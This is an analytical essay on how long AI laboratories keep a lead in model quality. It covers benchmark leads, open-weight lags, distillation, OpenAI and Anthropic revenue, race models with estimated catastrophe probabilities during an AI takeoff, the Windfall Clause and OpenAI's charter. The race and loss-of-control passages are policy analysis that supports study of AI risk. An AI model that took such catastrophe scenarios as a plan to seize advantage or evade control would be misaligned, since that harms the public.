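Sixteen models have held the highest score in turn, from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5.5 Pro. The median time before another company matched them was 90 days, nearly twice as long as a typical model stayed on top. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a 90-day lead equals about 3.5 points, slightly more than OpenAI gained between GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro.

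Small differences in score can change these figures a lot. OpenAI's o3 scored 147.06 in April 2025, and no other company's model reached that level until Gemini 3 Pro, 216 days later. But xAI's Grok 4 scored 146.91 after only 84 days, and the margin of error for o3 is about 1.5 points either way. When Epoch AI published its study of GPT-4's lead, it still ranked GPT-5.5 Pro first, although Claude Fable 5 was already out. Its later list puts Fable 5 ahead by less than one point. Another index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026), had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first in September 2026.

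### Models that nobody outside can use

Companies do not always release their best models. They may keep one back for safety, to save money, or to stop rivals from learning from it. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came from a model it had not released. Epoch AI also needs at least four test results to score a model, so a system that only its developer uses may never appear in its index.

Even released models may have existed for some time before the public could use them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that selected partners were using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find software flaws before its public release. In October 2026 Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which topped the Artificial Analysis index, but the blog thezvi complained that nobody could use it yet.

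The delay between announcement and release may also have decided who led in the spring of 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place from o1 in late March and lost it to o3 on 16 April. According to Epoch AI's records, OpenAI had announced o3 on 20 December 2024, three days after it released o1. If we counted from the announcement, Google might never have led, although the o3 that OpenAI released may have been better than the one it announced.

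The index therefore measures the order in which companies released their models, which matters to customers. It is weaker evidence of the order in which they reached a given level of capability. A measured lead could be longer or shorter than the real one, depending on which company was holding more back.

Developers can also train their models specifically to do well on the tests. This seems to be a particular problem with open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download.

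### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model with the best closed one on every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. On average, the open model was four months behind, compared with three months from 2023 to October 2025. The gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The four-month estimate depends on a generous definition of catching up. An open model counted as level with an older closed one unless the closed model was clearly better, given the uncertainty in both scores. If the open model had needed a higher score than the closed one, the average lag would have been six months.

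The gap is larger on private tests, which developers cannot prepare for. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The post also warns that some companies that host open models run them badly, which could make the gap look larger than it is. More recent figures in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months on a test of assembling furniture from pictures. Six months is probably a better estimate of the gap than four.

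Many of the best open-weight models come from China. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models of all kinds have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

### Whether the rivals work independently

The time a runner-up takes to catch up sometimes helps to show whether it worked independently or learned from the winner. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) assumes that a laboratory that instantly knew how a rival's new model worked would still need about three months to train its own. OpenAI overtook Gemini 3 Pro with GPT-5.2 Pro after 23 days, so it was probably already building that model, though it may have hurried the release.

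AI companies also reach the same scientific results at about the same time. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture about how long any method must take to solve certain logic problems. According to thezvi, Anthropic also posted a disproof, found by Claude and dated 16 October, and the two disproofs gave roughly the same limit on the time needed. If both are correct and neither company learned from the other, this is a multiple. But Anthropic dated its own result, and no outside body, like the one that holds structural biologists' data, recorded when each company began.

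Rival laboratories can share a lot of knowledge without copying each other. Google and OpenAI developed much of what every laboratory now uses, including the basic design of modern language models. Researchers also take what they know with them when they change jobs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and others have moved from OpenAI to the French company Mistral AI. The leading laboratories learn from others too, since they hire from universities and can study open models as easily as anyone else.

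Some laboratories have followed a leader. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the o1 series, which work through a problem at length before answering. Several other companies produced their own within months, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about a tenth of the computing power that o1 needed, although the figure for o1 is largely a guess. Knowing that the approach worked gave these companies the same kind of advantage that the rumour about the Clay problems gave OpenAI.

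A follower can also train its model on the leader's answers, a practice called distillation. Early in 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. Anthropic competes with these companies, and its accusation does not show how much they gained. Epoch AI cites an estimate that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens (short pieces of text) from Claude, whereas about 4 billion were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into other models.

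Experiments with DeepSeek-R1 show roughly what distillation can do. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's answers scored 94.3 percent on a mathematics test, against 97.3 percent for R1. The gap was wider on difficult science questions, at 62.1 percent against 71.5. The smallest model in the comparison, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored only 33.8 percent on the science questions. Distillation also cannot replace the training stage in which reasoning models learn from their own trial and error. Epoch AI concludes that distillation may let a company match a leader with several times less computing power, but probably not with ten times less.

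### What a follower's lag hides

When a rival follows quickly, the leader's contribution can look much smaller than it was. Suppose laboratory A releases a new kind of model, and B learns from it and releases an equally good one two months later. Laboratory C, working independently, would have taken a year longer than A. If the model is worth 100 units a year, A's counterfactual contribution is 100 units, because without A the world would have waited a year for C, and B would have had nobody to follow until then. Counting only A's two-month lead over B would put the contribution at about 17.

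We would probably never observe the year C would have needed on its own. Once A's model is out, C has good reason to drop its own approach and learn from A too, and it may then finish soon after B. A historian who looked only at release dates would see three laboratories finish almost together, and might take this as evidence that the invention was inevitable.

Something like this may have happened with reasoning models. If we remove OpenAI's models from the list of scores, the first model to reach the level of o1-mini is DeepSeek-R1, 130 days later. Google released a new version of its reasoning model the day after R1, but both companies had known since September that the approach worked, so the close timing doesn't show that they discovered it independently. Without OpenAI's example, the delay would probably have been longer than 130 days. It is hard to say how much longer, because other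 laboratories may already have been working on the idea, and OpenAI's researchers would presumably have taken it to another employer.

The correction is smaller when both companies were already training their models, as OpenAI and Google probably were in late 2025. It is larger for open-weight models that trail by half a year, because their developers had time to study the leaders' models and, if Anthropic is right, to train on those models' outputs.

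### Revenue and the order of arrival

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, before Anthropic had released a comparable chatbot. Anthropic may have had a similar model by then. It wrote in 2023 that it had trained its first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Epoch AI's public index has no scores for models from before 2023, so it cannot show whether that version was as good as ChatGPT.

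The table gives the two companies' revenue in billions of dollars. Most of Anthropic's figures come from its IPO prospectus, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) and Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). OpenAI's annual figures are from Mediafax's *Anthropic explodează* (2025). The third-quarter figures are from CzechCrunch's *OpenAI se topí ve ztrátách, Anthropic mu byznysově utíká* (2026), which cites OpenAI's presentation to investors. OpenAI's revenue for the first two quarters of 2026 is calculated from the growth rates in the same article.

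| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| 2025 | more than 12 (forecast in May 2025) | 4.6 |
| January to March 2026 | about 5.7 | 4.7 |
| April to June 2026 | about 6.7 | 11.6 |
| July to September 2026 | about 10 | about 17 |

In 2024 OpenAI's revenue was nearly ten times Anthropic's, but Anthropic passed it in the spring of 2026. Anthropic was also much closer to making a profit. In the third quarter it had an operating loss of $567 million, while OpenAI lost $10.9 billion before counting the shares it gave to employees.

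Revenue did not follow the index either. On the later list of scores, no Anthropic model ranked first between September 2024 and 9 June 2026, the period in which the company's revenue overtook OpenAI's. CzechCrunch credits Claude Code, a tool that does much of a programmer's work, for the rise. An index that averages many abilities can easily obscure a lead in the one businesses pay most for.

ChatGPT still benefited from its early start. In May 2025, two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, the Claude chatbot had only 2 percent of its traffic. ChatGPT had about 100 million paying users in late 2026. OpenAI also had the top-scoring model for most of that time, so it is unclear how much of this success came from being first and how much from improving the product afterwards.

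Anthropic's new lead may not last. Its customers mostly pay by usage, so they can move their work to a rival without waiting for a contract to end. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* attributes the slower growth of the third quarter partly to Anthropic's weaker position in practical model quality when OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 45 percent in three months, while OpenAI's grew by about 50 percent. OpenAI has also cut its prices to win business customers. When Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1 in September, it cost about 40 percent as much per task.

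On the other hand, Anthropic's existing customers spent roughly nine times as much as a year earlier, based on the net revenue retention of about 900 percent given in the prospectus. Customers who could easily leave have so far mostly stayed, though five of them provide about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue.

A three-month lead in model quality has been worth far less than a monopoly. OpenAI's losses give only some support to the old fear that imitators will wipe out an inventor's profit, because its rivals built their own models at great expense and much of OpenAI's spending goes on its next model.

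Investors seem to think OpenAI and Anthropic are worth about the same. In autumn 2026 OpenAI tried to raise money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, while Anthropic, which had 70 percent more revenue, offered its shares at a price that valued it at $1.26 trillion to $1.41 trillion. These valuations would be hard to justify if every lead continued to last about three months, so some investors may be betting that one lead will eventually become permanent.

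## What a lead in transformative AI could justify

A permanent lead would matter most in a race to build transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Winning would be worth more than any patent, and the competitors could endanger people outside the race.

### Giving up safety for speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams gain speed by taking fewer precautions. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI first. That team succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is enmity, how much a team minds losing to a rival. A disaster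 is worth 0 to every team.

Suppose there are n teams and nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε wins more often by ε/μ, and each extra win gains it s × e. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it is now ε more likely to cause a disaster. The two effects balance when

s = μ / (e × n)

When μ and e are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 in a two-team race and 0.2 in a five-team race, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent. If e were 0.5, both teams in a two-team race would take every precaution.

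If everyone's capability is public, the leader takes just enough risk to make it pointless for the runner-up to compete. Its safety is then its lead divided by e. With e equal to 1, a leader ahead by 0.5 takes half the possible precautions, and one ahead by 0.05 takes almost none. The average chance of disaster with two teams rises to 67 percent. In this model a narrow lead is the most dangerous, and public rankings of AI systems could increase the danger. The model leaves out anything useful that outsiders might do with the same information.

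*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker result that rivals race at full speed however large the catastrophe would be. A catastrophe would hurt a laboratory just as much if its rival caused it, so the size of the catastrophe does not affect the choice between going first and letting the rival go first. That reasoning fits a laboratory that cannot change the total risk, but a laboratory whose own speed adds to the risk has some reason to slow down.

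### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to calculate how much reason a laboratory has to race. His model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three laboratories devotes a fixed share of its computing power to developing more capable models, 5 percent to safety research, and the rest to serving customers. Safety research makes every later model less dangerous, but faster research shortens the period and so leaves less time for safety work.

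At full speed, with half the computing power going to research, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Gan took both figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development, and calls his numbers illustrative.

A laboratory that arrives a month later loses 0.25 percent of its expected payoff in interest and another 2.5 percent because it is less likely to win the commercial prize, which makes up half of the industry's value. Its delay makes the world a little safer, but only a third as much as a delay by all three laboratories would, because each laboratory's own work produces a third of the danger. The laboratory therefore waits only if a month's delay by all three would cut the cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added together) by at least 3 × 2.75, or about 8.3 percentage points.

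If one rule sets the same pace for everyone, nobody loses ground to a rival, and the calculation includes all of the danger. Waiting another month is then worthwhile if it cuts the hazard by just 0.25 points.

| | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Two laboratories racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Common rule, with a delay of at most a year | 30 months | 47% |
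| Three laboratories, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 69 months | 6% |

A single laboratory that adopts the slow pace achieves much less than a common rule would. Its rivals cut the share of computing power they spend on research only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. Publishing every finding immediately would work as well as the common rule, because no laboratory could then get ahead. Gan admits that in practice laboratories publish late and keep some research private.

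He also applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety audits but does not limit speed. In the model, if audits led every laboratory to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the racing laboratories would go faster, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54 percent.

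These results depend heavily on the inputs. Gan assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on research, then set the strength of their rivalry to match. The model shows how strong the rivalry would have to be to explain that pace, not that it is that strong. If full speed carried a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, a common rule would lower it to about 4 percent, and competition for the prize would explain less than half the difference on average. If the takeoff period were shorter than about 13 months, no strength of rivalry would fit the assumption.

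Gan also assumed that laboratories never change their pace partway through and that the danger ends with the takeoff period. His common rule maximises the laboratories' own payoffs. It leaves out customers' losses from waiting four more years and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. The 69-month figure is therefore not an estimate of the best pace for the public.

### When a short lead might last

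In Gan's model, a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a rival to the prize by 2.5, while a three-week head start multiplies them by only 1.05. If three laboratories are evenly matched, each has a 33.3 percent chance of winning, and a three-week lead raises one laboratory's chance to 34.5 percent.

A short lead might matter more if AI speeds up AI research. Gan assumes that research at the end of the takeoff period is ten times as fast as at the beginning with the same computing power. At full speed, a laboratory therefore needs about 15 months to get halfway up the capability scale and only three more to reach the top. A rival a few weeks behind near the end could be using much weaker models.

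Suppose B reaches the starting point three weeks after A, and both have the same growing supply of computing power. When B starts, A is about 1 percent of the way up the scale. Research then speeds up, so when A finishes, B is about 92 percent of the way up, and the gap in capability has grown from 1 point to 8. But B finishes only about a week after A, because it had more computing power at each stage than A had at the same stage.

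The lead lasts only if A can use it to hold B back. A might buy the chips B needs, win the customers whose fees pay for B's research, attack B's systems or persuade a government to stop B. Whether a week would be long enough depends on what the finished system can do, which nobody knows.

The evidence so far is against lasting leads. Other companies have typically matched the best model within about three months, and laboratories already use AI in their own research, but none has gained a lasting lead. Rivals have not given up, as they would in models where any small lead ends the race. But all this evidence predates Gan's takeoff period, so we can infer little from it about what would happen once that period begins.

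### The case for sharing the gain

If leads stay short, the winner has a weak claim to the whole gain. If transformative AI were worth $10 trillion a year for ten years, a three-week lead would account for about $0.6 trillion of the $100 trillion total. Under Nozick's time limit, the winner could claim no more than that, but a Shapley division would give it between a sixth and a half of the total.

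A's contribution may be negative if it gained the lead by hurrying. Getting AI three weeks earlier adds about 0.6 percent to its benefits. In Gan's baseline, one laboratory that speeds up by three weeks lowers the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by about 1.9 percent, so the expected loss is larger than the gain. With his lower estimate of the danger, the loss is about 0.4 percent and hurrying is barely worthwhile. Both comparisons count only the lost benefits of AI, not the people a catastrophe might kill.

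The public also has a claim that does not depend on the length of the lead. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Windfall Clause* that if AI brings a few companies enormous profits, humanity as a whole will have borne the risk. Unlike the loser of a patent race, most people exposed to a dangerous AI system never chose to take part. They could claim a share of the profits as compensation even if A were thirty years ahead.

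This also answers part of Sternberg's objection to sharing inherited wealth, that people who did nothing to create it deserve it no more than the inventor does. Here the public has contributed by bearing a risk without compensation.

Neither argument gives the runner-up much of a claim to the gain. B made no difference once A had succeeded, and B also exposed the public to risk. The arguments for sharing mainly support giving part of the gain to everybody.

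### Saying that somebody else would build it

In a 2015 email quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, Sam Altman, who was then planning OpenAI, told Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. "If it's going to happen anyway", he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

A laboratory that uses this argument to excuse the risk is judging itself by the difference it makes. If it then claims the whole gain because it built the system, it is judging itself by what it did. It can choose either standard, but it has to apply the same one to the risk and the gain.

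| Standard | Credit for the gain | Responsibility for the risk |
|---|---|---|
| What the laboratory did | All of it | All of it |
| What difference the laboratory made | A few weeks' worth | Whatever its haste or carelessness added |

OpenAI does not seem to have claimed both explicitly. In 2015 Altman planned for the technology to belong to the world through a non-profit. In September 2026 he wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. The tension is between the reason he gave for starting the company and its present ownership, which no longer limits what investors can earn.

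A laboratory could avoid the contradiction by claiming only entitlement. It could say that customers paid willingly, that the law lets it keep the money, and that it never claimed to deserve the whole gain. Glover's weapons scientist could defend keeping his salary in the same way. But a laboratory that makes this argument cannot complain of injustice if a legislature raises the tax on its future profits.

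The excuse also depends on rivals acting the same way whatever the laboratory did. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. The release of ChatGPT may be an example. According to HotNews' *„Război total”. În culisele luptei pentru putere*, which draws on reporting by Reuters, OpenAI learned in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Altman told his staff to hurry, and the company released ChatGPT two weeks later.

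### Replies on the winner's behalf

In his email, Altman wanted somebody other than Google to win the race to build AI, and a laboratory can argue that who builds it matters more than when. Suppose B's system would have been worth 10 percent less because B would have used it less well. A's contribution then rises from 5.8 to about 105 of the 1,000 units, and nearly all of that comes from A winning instead of B. The difference could be much larger if B would have used the system to seize power.

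Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch*, reports that Altman casts the race as one between democracies and authoritarian governments. That is a serious reason to care who wins, but it does not support an American laboratory's claim against a rival that is also American. It also justifies controlling the technology more than keeping the profits, since a company could keep AI from authoritarian governments and still share the money.

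Every laboratory can say this about itself. Herbst (2026), in *The Clause That Can’t Fire*, writes of the companies' chief executives that "each thinks he's the safe pair of hands". They cannot all be right. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who fear falling behind a rival could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

Another reply is that the laboratories may have added a great deal together, though each added little. If all of them had stayed out, the world might have waited many years for the technology. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the boom in generative AI might not have arrived so quickly without the rivalry between the two companies. This is a good argument for rewarding the industry as a whole, which a market with several sellers already does. But it gives the winner no special claim, and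 it makes the laboratories jointly responsible for the risk. In Gan's baseline, adding a fourth laboratory raises the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 81 percent.

Investors can say that they risked large sums. Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019 and more than $13 billion by 2024, for a share of profits capped at 100 times its initial investment, according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*. A return of 100 times the stake breaks even, on average, if the chance of success is one in a hundred. Those terms may have been reasonable in 2019.

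In late 2024 other investors put in $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI became an ordinary for-profit company with no cap on profits. OpenAI restructured in October 2025, and two months later the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank completed an investment of $41 billion. This is some evidence that the industry would attract less money if profits were capped. But by then ChatGPT had succeeded, so the odds of success were much better than in 2019, and investors should have needed a smaller multiple of their money. The incentive argument can justify a high return on a long shot, but the return should fall as the odds improve.

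The last reply is that followers depended on leaders, so a short lead understates what the leader contributed. That is often true, and reasoning models and distillation showed how large the understatement can be. But OpenAI and Anthropic depended on each other. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* describes Dario Amodei as one of the key figures behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, the models that came before ChatGPT. He later left to found Anthropic, so part of what OpenAI could claim as the leader's contribution was the work of people who now run its closest rival.

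### The Windfall Clause

Before anyone knows who will win, a company could also promise to share its gains. According to EA Forum's *Windfall clause*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested such a promise. O'Keefe and colleagues worked out the terms at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, which published a report in January 2020. A company that signed would give away part of any profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could have produced them. The rate would rise with the company's profits as a share of world output.

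| Annual profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this band that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In O'Keefe and colleagues' example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion. It would owe 1 percent of the $2.4 trillion in the second band and 20 percent of the $2.3 trillion in the third, or about $488 billion in all.

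That is a large gift, but the company keeps 90 percent of its profit. It would owe the same amount whether it led its rivals by three weeks or thirty years, so the clause doesn't correct for a narrow lead. It fits the argument about risk better, because the money would go to people everywhere rather than to the runner-up.

Now is a good time for AI companies to sign a windfall clause, a promise to donate part of any extremely large profits, because the frontier laboratories are nearly level and none can count on winning. Signing now would also cost little. For a company with a 1 percent chance of such profits, O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost at $649 million in present value, about 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. They think American courts would allow it, because judges assess such a decision by what directors could expect when they made it. Facebook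 gave Mark Zuckerberg share options in 2005, when the company was small, and the grant did not become improper because he later made more than $5.3 billion from them.

Governments could tax the profits instead, which O'Keefe and colleagues accept might be better. They prefer the clause for now because it needs only a company's consent, not a political majority, and because the money can cross borders. They also worry that companies would avoid paying through loopholes and accounting, and admit that the clause alone can't stop a company determined to break its commitment.

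Sharing might also make the race safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds the clause to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model. Losing matters less to a laboratory that benefits from the winner's profits, which in that model means lower enmity and more precautions. In Gan's model, cutting the prize by two thirds lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent. But the clause takes only about a tenth in the example above. If Gan's prize were cut by a tenth, a racing laboratory would accept a month's delay for a hazard reduction of about 7.9 points instead of 8.3, which would hardly change its pace.

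With world output somewhat above $100 trillion, a company would owe nothing under the clause until its annual profit passed about $100 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic were still making losses in late 2026. Separately, OpenAI's non-profit foundation owns about a quarter of the company's shares, so it stands to receive a larger part of any windfall than the clause would take in the 2060 example.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

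In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the late stages of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a competitive race without time for precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the rival succeeding within two years. The charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

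The charter fits the case for sharing unusually well because OpenAI wrote that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to succeed, so coming first had no value for its own sake. The promise could also reduce the danger. If one of the three laboratories in Gan's baseline joined another, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 53 percent, assuming the remaining two raced as his model predicts.

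In practice OpenAI decides whether the promise applies, because it would judge whether a rival shared its values, whether the rival was careful enough, and how likely it was to succeed. The promise is hardest to apply in a close race. If two laboratories are weeks apart, both may have a better-than-even chance of reaching AGI within two years, and each can think it will get there first.

OpenAI's website still carried the charter in June 2026, but the company had already published newer principles. index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* reports that the April 2026 version does not mention stepping aside for a rival, and calls the change on competition a complete reversal. The omission is awkward because OpenAI says in *Our principles* that it will be transparent about when, how and why its operating principles change. In June, OpenAI (2026)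 wrote in its public policy agenda that five core principles guide its work, and listed them without mentioning the promise. The company has not clearly withdrawn the promise, but relying on it would be unwise.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the promise even harder to interpret in September 2026. When the company launched GPT-6 Astra, he welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" and said he personally thought AGI had arrived, according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*. If he is right, no rival can now reach AGI before OpenAI, and the promise has lapsed. But Tech Trenches points out that the launch materials did not show how Astra met the charter's definition. Astra was level with Anthropic's best model on an independent index that month, so Anthropic could have claimed AGI on much the same evidence.

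In late November OpenAI proposed common limits for all laboratories instead. Its *People must remain in control of the future* rejects "a race in which one company should emerge as the sole winner". It argues that a laboratory should have to show that its safeguards are sufficient before its models pass each new threshold of capability. OpenAI wrote that its own pause in September had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that shared standards would protect more cautious companies from this.

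Gan's results support that reasoning, since a rule for everyone reduces the danger much more than one company's restraint. But such a rule would protect OpenAI's market position, whereas the charter called for OpenAI to give it up.
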